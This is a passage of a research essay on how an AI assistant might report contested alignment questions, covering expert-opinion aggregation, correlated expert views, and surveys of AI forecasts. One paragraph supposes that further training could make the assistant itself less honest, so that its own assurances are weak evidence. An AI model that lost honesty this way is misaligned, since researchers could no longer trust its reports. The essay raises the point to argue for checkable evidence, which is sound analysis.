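Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, tested a rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and it did better than several widely used methods. Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why such rules help. Each forecaster knows she has seen only part of the evidence, so she stays nearer to 50% than the group as a whole should. Random errors also pull an average towards the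 middle, because a forecast that should be near 100% has more room to err downwards than upwards.

Extremizing helps less when people have already pooled what they know. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams that were good at sharing information gained little from it. Alignment researchers read many of the same papers and forum posts, so a power that suited volunteers working separately would probably be too high for them. If the researchers' average credence were 70% and that was already the right probability, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 would turn it into 89% and worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.25, the same score as always saying 50%.

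A third approach, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the answer. She scores well if her ranges are narrow and contain the answer about 90% of the time. Her weight is the product of her scores for calibration and narrowness, and experts who are too badly calibrated can get no weight. For honesty training, the organisers could ask how far honesty scores fell in a dozen unpublished training runs.

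Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested performance weighting in 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the rest. On a score that combined calibration and narrowness, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, which were about twice as informative, though equal weighting was better calibrated. The comparison provides little direct evidence about the questions the studies were commissioned to answer, since the true answers to those seldom became known.

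All these methods start from what researchers believe, so a developer who rejects matching can still have good reason to survey researchers. But she would have to ask for probabilities instead of votes. To choose a power for extremizing or weights for the experts, she would also need past questions with known answers, and a young field has few of those.

### When nobody knows how good the model's judgement is

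Someone who favours matching can accept all of this and still distrust the assistant's own probability. Its 65% is useful only if its estimates on similar questions have been accurate, and a new research topic may offer no similar questions to check. Specialists have watched training runs and remember failures they never published. If their judgement is the best evidence available, the assistant shouldn't override it merely because it has read a lot.

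The honesty question adds a difficulty because it concerns systems like the assistant. If further training does make models less honest, the assistant may be one of the affected models, and its assurance that honesty lasts would then be very weak evidence. A probability that the model produced itself is harder to audit than a reported share of specialists, which anyone can check against the original survey.

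These are good reasons to report what specialists think and to give their views a lot of weight. They don't justify sampling an answer from the range of specialists' views, because a researcher who receives a single answer can't check it against a survey. They also don't require the assistant's probability for a claim to equal the share of specialists who accept it. An unproven assistant could start from the specialists' average credence and move away from it only as its forecasts on resolved questions prove accurate.

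Another reply is that some questions have no agreed test, and the Brier score needs an outcome. If researchers can't agree what would show that a highly capable model is honest and not just good at recognising tests, nobody can score an assistant's estimate of 65%, and a developer can't train the assistant to give a better one. A survey can at least measure how many researchers hold each view.

For such questions, the share of researchers who support each answer may be the most informative number anyone has. Sorensen and colleagues suggested reporting this support. They mention reporting each answer's certainty as an alternative, but noted in 2024 that language models struggled with this. When no one will ever find out whether the certainty was justified, support is the safer figure to give. It isn't a probability, so the assistant should label it as the share of a named group. If part of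 the question can be tested, such as whether the model will pass a set of hidden checks next year, the assistant could also give a probability for that part alone.

### Believing the same thing and working on the same thing

Even a perfectly calibrated assistant could harm a field that relied on it. Suppose researchers have two approaches to making honesty last, A and B, and based on the evidence, A has a 70% chance of being the one that works. If the assistant tells every researcher this, and each then chooses the likelier approach, nobody works on B. Sorensen and colleagues cite research showing that outcomes become less fair when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Similarly, a whole scientific field could neglect the same idea.

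In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined scientists trying to discover the structure of a molecule by either of two methods. Each extra person on a method usually helps less than the one before, so a community can do better if some of its members pursue the less promising method, even when they all agree that it is less promising. Kitcher concluded that how strongly scientists should believe a theory is a separate question from how many of them should work on it.

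An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Let 100 researchers divide between A and B, with n of them on A. Exactly one approach can work, and A has a 70% chance of being that one. Every h researchers on the approach that can work halve the chance that it remains unfinished. The chance of success is then

$$P = 0.7\,(1-2^{-n/h}) + 0.3\,(1-2^{-(100-n)/h})$$

| Researchers needed to halve the chance of failure (h) | Best split (A/B) | Success with best split | Success at 70/30 | Success at 50/50 | Success with everyone on A |
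|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56/44 | 97.1% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 69.9% |
| 50 | 81/19 | 54.2% | 53.7% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 100/0 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 29.3% | 35.0% |

The credences are the same in every row, but the best split ranges from nearly even to everyone on A. When a small team is enough to finish the work, it makes sense to staff both approaches well. When the work needs most of the field, neither approach is likely to be finished if researchers split up. An even split beats 70/30 in the top row, although it ignores the evidence about A and B.

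A 70/30 split is always close to the best split in this table, though never the best itself, so it would be a reasonable rule of thumb for someone who didn't know how quickly extra researchers stop helping. But an assistant that matches opinion may not produce that split. If all 100 researchers agree that A has a 70% chance of success, they all favour A, and an assistant that matched a survey of which approach they favour would recommend A to everyone. In the top row, that would cut the chance of success from 97% to 70%.

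Kitcher also argued that ambition can help. Researchers who want credit for a discovery have a reason to avoid a crowded approach, where each has a smaller chance of making it. In the top row, if everyone on the successful approach had an equal chance of the credit, researchers who cared only about credit would settle into a split of about 74/26 and succeed 94.6% of the time, far more often than if they all followed the evidence to A.

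Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, considered the role of time in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using the cause of stomach ulcers as his example. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, turned out to be right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

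In Zollman's simulations, each scientist repeatedly tries whichever of two methods she currently thinks is better, and learns from her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. If everyone sees everyone's results, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade the whole community to abandon it. Nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections are more likely to end up with the better method, because some members go on testing it for longer. Communities whose members begin with stronger opinions are also more likely to end up with it. But a community with both few connections and very strong opinions may never agree, so the diversity of opinion has to be temporary.

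An assistant that everyone consults could in effect connect all the researchers in a field, spreading each early result to everyone at once. It is uncertain how much this would matter. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) reports that fewer connections help only in a narrow range of cases where learning is hard, for example when two competing methods are almost equally good or the evidence is thin. Honesty training may be one of those cases, since large training runs are expensive and researchers dispute the tests.

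Zollman's work gives matching more support than Kitcher's does. The scientists in his models always work on what they believe in, so an assistant that didn't change the spread of belief wouldn't change the spread of effort either. But matching only preserves the diversity a field already has, which may be much less than the field needs. By the 1970s hardly any specialists believed the bacterial theory of ulcers, so an assistant that matched them would hardly ever have mentioned it.

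A more direct solution is for the assistant to treat what is true and what to work on as separate questions. It could give every researcher the same 70% probability for approach A, then add that 95 of the field's 100 research groups already work on A, so one more group would probably achieve more on B. This advice requires data on who is working on what, which a developer can't get from a survey of beliefs. It would spread researchers across approaches without misleading any of them.

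### What developers ask of their models

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on this subject, and those rules are closer to Wagner and Abend's position than to sampling. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 with Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific bodies, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. A model that simply adopted the specialists' shares as its own probabilities would not meet this standard.

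Anthropic also wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. An assistant that thought the honesty probably wouldn't last, but told one researcher in five that it would, would break this rule. The rule doesn't cover what Anthropic calls performative assertions, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. A researcher could therefore ask Claude to answer as a randomly chosen specialist might, and Claude could give a sampled answer without being dishonest.

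The document also addresses the worry that a whole field could hear the same views from one AI. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views, to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and to avoid making people's views more alike. But Anthropic also considers deliberately vague answers a form of cowardice, so Claude shouldn't say "too early to say" just to avoid an argument. A business that builds on Claude can turn off the balanced perspectives, such as for debate practice. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may not always behave as the document describes.

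OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to default to objectivity, avoid steering users with an agenda, clarify uncertain details, and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists that version's rules by how easily someone can override them. "Assume an objective point of view" is a default that users can change, and "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline. A researcher could therefore ask for only one side's case.

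According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated the Spec on 18 August 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for contested research questions because users often assume an answer when they ask about them. For example, a user who asks "Since honesty training doesn't last, what should we use instead?" is assuming something specialists disagree about.

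### Settled, testable and untestable questions

On settled questions, both of Wagner and Abend's objections apply in full, and the replies to them are weak. The field doesn't need more people to test the dissenting answer, and the assistant can cite the results instead of relying on expert opinion.

The difference between the share of researchers who hold a view and the probability that it is true matters most on open questions that somebody will eventually settle, such as whether a named model will pass fixed tests after a given course of training. On these questions, the assistant can average specialists' probabilities, extremize them or weight them by past performance, and each new result shows whether the assistant or the specialists deserve more trust. Until the results arrive, the assistant should use the specialists' credences as evidence. Kitcher's and Zollman's arguments also apply,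 but they concern which experiments people run, not what outcome the assistant should predict.

Where researchers have no agreed test, the objection to sampled answers still holds, because one view drawn at random hides the others. The share of researchers who hold a view is still not the probability that it is right, but nobody can measure the difference. A developer who uses performance weights has to base them on other questions. The case for spreading effort across approaches also applies, but in both Kitcher's and Zollman's models, scientists can recognise success. Researchers who can't agree on what counts as success may disagree indefinitely, in which case the diversity that was supposed to be temporary would become permanent.

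## Correlated views within laboratories and schools of thought

If 30 people at one laboratory expect the honesty to wear away, they may have done 30 separate investigations or sat through the same presentation. A survey records 30 answers either way. As with the ten researchers who each said 60%, the more their evidence overlaps, the less each extra opinion adds.

### Why colleagues agree

Colleagues often share data. Everyone in a laboratory may know its one expensive set of training experiments in detail, but know other laboratories' experiments only from papers. If a scoring mistake in the shared experiments made a model's honesty look fragile, it would mislead everyone there.

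Supervisors pass on their views about which methods to trust, and students take those views to their next jobs. This is one way researchers in several laboratories come to share an approach and form a school of thought. Junior researchers also depend on senior ones for supervision, evaluation and promotion. In the interview study *What helps and hinders reproducible research?*, an early-career natural scientist described people making it clear, without saying so directly, that they wanted data removed or adjusted.

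Hiring can produce agreement even if colleagues don't influence each other. If a laboratory recruits people who already like its approach, they will have similar opinions from the day they arrive. A field can likewise attract people who already accept its premise. Incentives also encourage agreement, because everyone at a company that sells safety-trained models benefits if the training works.

Broad confidentiality agreements could also make a company's researchers look more unanimous than they are. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that such agreements kept them from voicing their concerns publicly.

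### What correlation does to a survey

Suppose all 300 researchers in a field answer a survey, and 210 say the model's honesty will wear away. The share is 70%, even if most of the 210 are repeating what the head of their laboratory thinks. A developer who only wants to match the field's views doesn't need to correct for correlation, but she does if she has heard from only some of the laboratories, or if she wants to use the 70% as evidence about what will happen to the model.

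The within-laboratory correlation, ρ, compares how often colleagues agree with how often researchers from different laboratories agree. For a yes/no question it is roughly

$$\rho = \frac{A_w - A_b}{1 - A_b}$$

where A<sub>w</sub> is the chance that two colleagues give the same answer and A<sub>b</sub> is the chance that two people from different laboratories do. On an evenly split question, people from different laboratories agree half the time. If colleagues agree 60% of the time, ρ is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

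Now suppose the 300 researchers come from ten laboratories of 30, which the organisers picked at random from a much larger number. The result depends heavily on which ten they happened to pick. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which for groups of size m is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.2 = 6.8$$

Dividing 300 by 6.8 gives an effective sample size of about 44, so the 300 answers estimate the field's views only as precisely as answers from 44 people picked individually at random. On an evenly split question, the 95% margin of error grows from about 6 percentage points to about 15.

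Asking fewer people in each of more laboratories helps a lot. With three people from each of 100 laboratories, the design effect is only 1.4 and the effective number is 214. The organisers can avoid the problem altogether by drawing individuals at random from a list of the whole field, because they then no longer depend on a few laboratories.

Organisers often reach people through their institutions, as the Durham team did when it surveyed scientists about COVID-19. Its 6,807 respondents came from 30 institutions, or about 227 each. If those institutions were equal in size and a random selection of the world's, a correlation of just 0.01 within them would reduce the effective number of respondents to about 2,100. Even a tiny correlation can have a large effect when groups are this big, though 2,100 is still plenty for a question on which 93% agree.

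### How much many agreeing experts show about the truth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied what someone learns from experts whose errors are correlated. Suppose each researcher estimates how many points a model's honesty score will fall. Everyone's error has the same variance, σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the error in the average of n estimates is then

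$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of k independent estimates would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$k = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 300 researchers and a correlation of 0.2, this is 300/60.8, or about 4.9.

| Researchers asked | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 4.4 |
| 300 | 4.9 |
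| No limit | 5.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 5. Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is their own. Averaging more estimates cancels the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper limits as remarkably low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, find it surprising how little an extra correlated expert usually adds. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* adds that agreement between judges varies widely across areas of expertise, so a value of ρ from medicine, for example, should not be used for alignment.

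The same 300 people therefore count as 44 independent estimates by one calculation and five by the other. The design effect assumes that errors in different laboratories are independent. Under that assumption, each laboratory of 30 counts as 4.4 independent estimates, and ten laboratories count as 44. Clemen and Winkler's figure of five assumes that researchers in different laboratories share errors as much as colleagues in the same laboratory do, perhaps because they have all read the same papers or trust the same flawed test.

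The truth is probably in between. If the correlation is 0.2 within laboratories but only 0.05 between them, the effective number is about 15. A weak correlation across the field matters more than a strong one within each laboratory, because most pairs of researchers work in different places. An AI assistant that gave everyone the same answer could increase the correlation across the field.

The design effect uses the correlation between researchers' answers, while Clemen and Winkler's formula uses the correlation between their errors. If researchers all estimate the fall in honesty correctly, their answers agree perfectly but they share no error. A survey can therefore show how much colleagues agree without showing how strong the evidence from their agreement is.

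### Whether dependent agreement adds any evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether a second opinion counts for anything if it depends on the first. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), argued that it depends on whether the second person would have agreed even if the first were wrong. In terms of odds, hearing the second opinion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

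$$\frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first accepts the claim, claim true})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first accepts the claim, claim false})}$$

Suppose the head of a laboratory says the honesty will wear away, and her student agrees. If he would repeat anything she said, he is certain to agree whether she is right or wrong, so his agreement adds no evidence. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If the student always agrees when she is right but catches a quarter of her mistakes, his agreement is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong. For an unconnected researcher who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, the ratio would be 0.8/0.2, or 4.

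Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that people who rely on someone else can still add evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett illustrates Lackey's argument with students who copy answers in a logic exam. If Chad checks Beth's answer before copying it, his agreement makes the answer more credible. Even if he only considers whether Beth is usually right, his decision to copy her is some evidence that she is reliable. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous dependence. She accepts that blind copying adds no evidence, but thinks the copier's failure to reason properly explains this without a special rule about dependence.

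Barnett answers with an example in which everybody reasons properly. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them without mistakes. If Dawn judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, an onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely, because one method has failed and nothing indicates which. The millions provide no more evidence than one person using their method would.

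That is a convincing case against simply counting how many people hold a view, and something similar happens in laboratories. Thirty competent people who all judge honesty with the same test suite may contribute little more than one of them would. Lackey is right about the student who checks, but Goldman's ratio already gives that student's agreement some weight. Much of their disagreement seems to be over whether to call that student dependent.

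Barnett proposes testing how well one person's opinion could have been predicted from another's. If knowing the laboratory head's view lets us predict the student's with certainty, their agreement counts as only one opinion. By the same reasoning, a company researcher who says that her employer's safety training will fail deserves more attention than an equally competent colleague who repeats the company's position.

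Barnett's test also reveals a problem with sampled answers. Suppose 300 researchers with no view on a question ask an assistant that samples its answers in proportion to the results of an old survey, and each adopts the answer they get. A new survey would find roughly the old shares, and colleagues would agree no more often than strangers, so the estimated ρ would be about zero. The 300 answers would look independent but would contain no new evidence, because anyone who had seen the old survey could have predicted the totals.

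### Do tightly connected communities get more things wrong?

*Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared published claims that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a gene (roughly, how active the gene is) with a large set of automated experiments. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

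They collected 51,292 claims from 3,363 papers. To study the communities behind the claims, they focused on 2,493 that were supported by more than one paper and for which the automated experiments gave a consistent direction. They called a community centralised if a few people had written many of the papers on a claim while most contributors had written only one.

| Feature of the research on a claim | Odds ratio for replication, lowest to highest value | 95% interval |
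|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27–0.48 |
| Independence of authors | 6.31 | 4.07–9.79 |
| Independence of methods | 6.30 | 3.44–11.53 |
| Independence of earlier papers cited | 5.53 | 2.58–11.84 |

An odds ratio of 0.36 is a large effect. If, hypothetically, the least centralised claims replicated 75% of the time, the most centralised would replicate about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. But the four features overlap. When Danchev and colleagues combined all their predictors in one model, centralisation and the amount of published support largely accounted for the effects of the others. They also estimated that a widely supported claim studied only by a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

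Papers with authors in common agreed on the direction of the effect in 98.9% of 2,514 pairs, compared with 88.9% of 20,846 pairs with no shared authors. If both sets of pairs covered similar claims, the formula for ρ would give about 0.9. That is far higher than the 0.2 assumed for laboratories, but it describes published findings. A team has good reasons not to publish a result that contradicts its last paper, and its members may disagree more in private.

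The results don't prove that centralisation causes errors. Outside researchers might avoid a claim because they already suspect it is weak, leaving its original team to write most of the papers on it. The automated experiments are also an imperfect check, since only 41% of the effects in the full set held up consistently across experimental conditions. More generally, *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* finds that, in a mathematical model of science, repeated confirmation of a result doesn't guarantee that a community reaches the truth.

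Still, the pattern is what we would expect if connected teams share mistakes. It gives a developer a reason to care whether ten papers on honesty training come from ten teams or one, though the effect could be much larger or smaller in alignment.

### How climate scientists weight related models

Climate scientists have a similar problem when they compare projections from many institutions' computer models, because the institutions share ideas and sometimes large parts of their code. The usual approach, "one model one vote", counts a near-copy as if it were independent.

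Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, propose giving model i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1+\sum_{j \ne i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

and then rescaling so that the weights add up to one. D<sub>i</sub> is the distance between the model's output and real observations, so the top of the fraction shrinks as the model gets less accurate. S<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between two models' outputs, so the bottom grows when a model has close relatives. The constants σ<sub>D</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub> determine how quickly the weight falls with inaccuracy and how close two models must be to count as similar.

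Suppose three models are equally accurate, but two are identical and the third is very different. The identical models each have a denominator of 2 and the third has a denominator of about 1, so the weights are 25%, 25% and 50%. Equal weighting would have given the identical models two-thirds of the total. Adding a third copy would leave the copies' combined weight at 50%.

Knutti and colleagues tested their weighting scheme on Arctic sea ice. Some models showed almost no September ice even today, while others showed more in 2100 than there is now. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted projection pointed to a nearly ice-free September by 2100, while the unweighted range was inconclusive. But their results hardly changed when they varied the penalty for similarity, so the gain here seems to have come mainly from favouring accurate models.

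They also acknowledge that the scheme might penalize two independent models for both approaching the truth, since that makes them more alike. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *ESD Reviews*, argue that models ought to agree wherever good observations constrain them, so independence matters only where the observations leave room for different choices. Likewise, two laboratories that agree because each measured the same thing correctly shouldn't be penalized.

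For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend "institutional democracy", which means using one model per institution. They add that users should remove near-copies submitted by different institutions, and should keep more than one model from the same institution if the models' approaches really differ. They warn that the rule may stop working as institutions increasingly build models together.

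Part of Knutti's formula carries over to researchers. A developer could estimate how similar two laboratories are from their shared data, methods and authors. Danchev and colleagues measured this kind of overlap between papers by dividing the number of items two papers shared by the number that appeared in either. The accuracy half of the formula is harder to reproduce, because the developer would need past results to compare with each laboratory's predictions. Abramowitz and colleagues discourage weighting models without testing the weights on data not used to choose them. A developer can't do that for an open question with no agreed test.

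### Weighting by person, laboratory or line of evidence

Suppose 100 specialists work in five laboratories, and each answers yes or no when asked whether the honesty will wear away.

| Laboratory | Researchers | Say it wears away | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 (20%) | The company's private tests |
| B | 20 | 16 (80%) | A public set of training runs |
| C | 10 | 8 (80%) | The same public runs |
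| D | 10 | 8 (80%) | The same public runs |
| E | 10 | 2 (20%) | Studies of the model's internal workings |

Counting people gives 44% for "wears away". Counting each laboratory equally gives 56%, because B, C and D then have three votes out of five. Counting each line of evidence equally gives 40%, because those three laboratories rely on the same training runs and share one vote out of three.

Without its accuracy term, the climate formula gives 46% if B, C and D each have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, because they analyse the shared runs in somewhat different ways. Each then gets a weight of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or one half, so together they count as one and a half laboratories.

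Each rule also rewards a different behaviour. Laboratory A could split into five laboratories of ten without anyone changing jobs or opinions, or it could hire 50 more people with the same mix of views.

| What gets equal weight | Original result | After A splits into five | After A hires 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 44% | 44% | 36% |
| Each laboratory | 56% | 40% | 56% |
| Each line of evidence | 40% | 40% | 40% |
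| Each laboratory, reduced for similarity | 46% | 46% | 46% |

Counting people lets a rich company change the result by hiring more of them. If laboratories are counted instead, a laboratory can gain influence by splitting into several, which costs almost nothing. In this example, splitting A into five would turn the majority for "wears away" into a minority. The similarity rule prevents this as long as somebody recognises that A's five parts are still the same laboratory.

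Counting lines of evidence rewards anyone who can present one line as two. If A persuaded the developer that its private tests were two separate studies, the result would fall from 40% to 35%. This rule also gives C and D no extra weight for checking B's work, although a careful check can expose a mistake. Deciding which studies are separate also takes a specialist's judgement, and specialists may disagree.

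Which count to use depends on its purpose. If the assistant is supposed to match the specialists, only the count of people is suitable, because neither 56% nor 40% is the share of specialists who hold the view. If a developer wants to estimate whether the honesty will last, lines of evidence are a better starting point, but the resulting percentage isn't a probability because it ignores how strong each line is.

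An assistant can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting the distribution of views. It could tell a researcher that 44 of 100 specialists expect the honesty to fade, that half of the 100 work at one company where most expect it to last, and that most of those who expect it to fade rely on the same public training runs. This is more useful than any of the weighted figures alone, and it lets the researcher decide how much weight to give the public runs.

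### Measuring the correlation among AI researchers

The 0.2 in these examples is an assumption. Measuring it would require a survey of AI researchers that records where each person works and includes several people from each of many laboratories. Surveying 30 people at each of ten laboratories would give a poor estimate, very roughly 0.2 plus or minus 0.17. Surveying ten people at each of 40 laboratories would narrow the margin to about 0.10, with only a third more people.

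The Durham method could supply this kind of data. But answers can differ between institutions for reasons other than opinion, such as the wording that probably lowered agreement at CONICET. To protect people in small teams, an independent organisation could collect the answers, calculate ρ and publish only that figure.

Finding out why colleagues agree takes more than one survey. If researchers who move between laboratories share their new colleagues' views before they arrive, hiring explains much of the agreement. If their views change afterwards, their colleagues or the laboratory's data probably influenced them. Comparing anonymous answers with the same groups' public statements would give some idea of how much employers' restrictions affect those statements.

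None of this would measure the correlation between errors, which Clemen and Winkler's formula needs. The forecasts of training runs suggested earlier could provide it if people at many laboratories took part. The correlation might also differ between questions, as it does for climate models. Researchers could make unrelated mistakes about whether a named model will pass a fixed set of tests next year, yet all share a mistaken assumption about systems that nobody has built.

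## How much the choice of population changes forecasts about AI

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of researchers the honesty question, but survey organisers have often asked when AI will match human workers and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. If the choice of population matters for an alignment assistant, answers to these questions should differ between populations. Most of the surveys differ in wording and date as well as population, so the best place to start is a panel whose organisers asked several groups the same questions at the same time.

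### Three groups, one set of questions

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed such a panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three surveys included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Most of the members of the public had already taken part in the institute's earlier studies, so they are probably more interested in forecasting than most people.

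The institute looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult, such as people who had written highly cited papers. Of the 4,013 people on its main lists, 280 (7%) took part, and others joined through referrals. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who work on the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. Reweighting the answers to correct for nonresponse hardly changed the main results.

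The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the institute's panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's strict definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this if it happened. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

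Three years is a small gap, since the median expert put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and another 25% on some year after 2065. An assistant that told a researcher "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050" would be off by more than three years, because it would leave out the condition that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is approximate because it treats two medians as if one person had given both.

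Forecasts can also be misread when the question asks experts to predict what their panel will say. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of panellists would choose the "rapid" AI progress scenario in 2030, but reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. The institute revised its report after a reader pointed out the difference. A panellist who was sure that progress would be slow could still have answered 23% if she expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

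The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In nine months the experts moved by 0.20, slightly more than the 0.17 that now separates them from the superforecasters. A developer who matched experts from the summer of 2025 would therefore be about as far from today's experts as one who matched today's superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters also spread their probabilities over the levels in nearly the same way. The total variation distance between their average forecasts is about 0.05 if everything below level 8 counts as one category.

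Matching the public makes a bigger difference. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Among the experts, Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. But with about 76 people in a group, two groups' percentages can easily differ by 16 points through chance alone, so a real difference of ten points could go unnoticed. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the comparison is weak evidence about the people who build the most advanced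 models. Leaders of those companies expect human-level AI much sooner than most of the panel does.

### Forecasts that can already be checked

METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, records how long skilled people need for software tasks and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. When the spring 2026 survey opened, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The institute asked what the record would be by the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours.

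| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast for December and about 20 minutes below the other two groups' forecasts. Even if the record doubled only once a year after that, it would reach eight hours around September 2027, before any of the three median dates. The choice of population matters because the superforecasters' median date and the public's are nine years apart, but all three groups' dates are probably too late.

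In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute writes that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In its survey in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, when earlier models had solved three between them, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters had forecast too low on three older benchmarks.

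People with much shorter timelines did better on some questions. The website AI Digest ran an open survey on how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, describes the participants as junior, with fairly short timelines and high estimates of catastrophic risk. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is a reason to take that date more seriously, but not a strong one, because someone can predict next year's test scores well without knowing how high a score a model needs before it can do everyone's job.

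### Published AI authors

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed authors at major AI conferences four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 people took part in the 2023 survey, about 15% of those it reached. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

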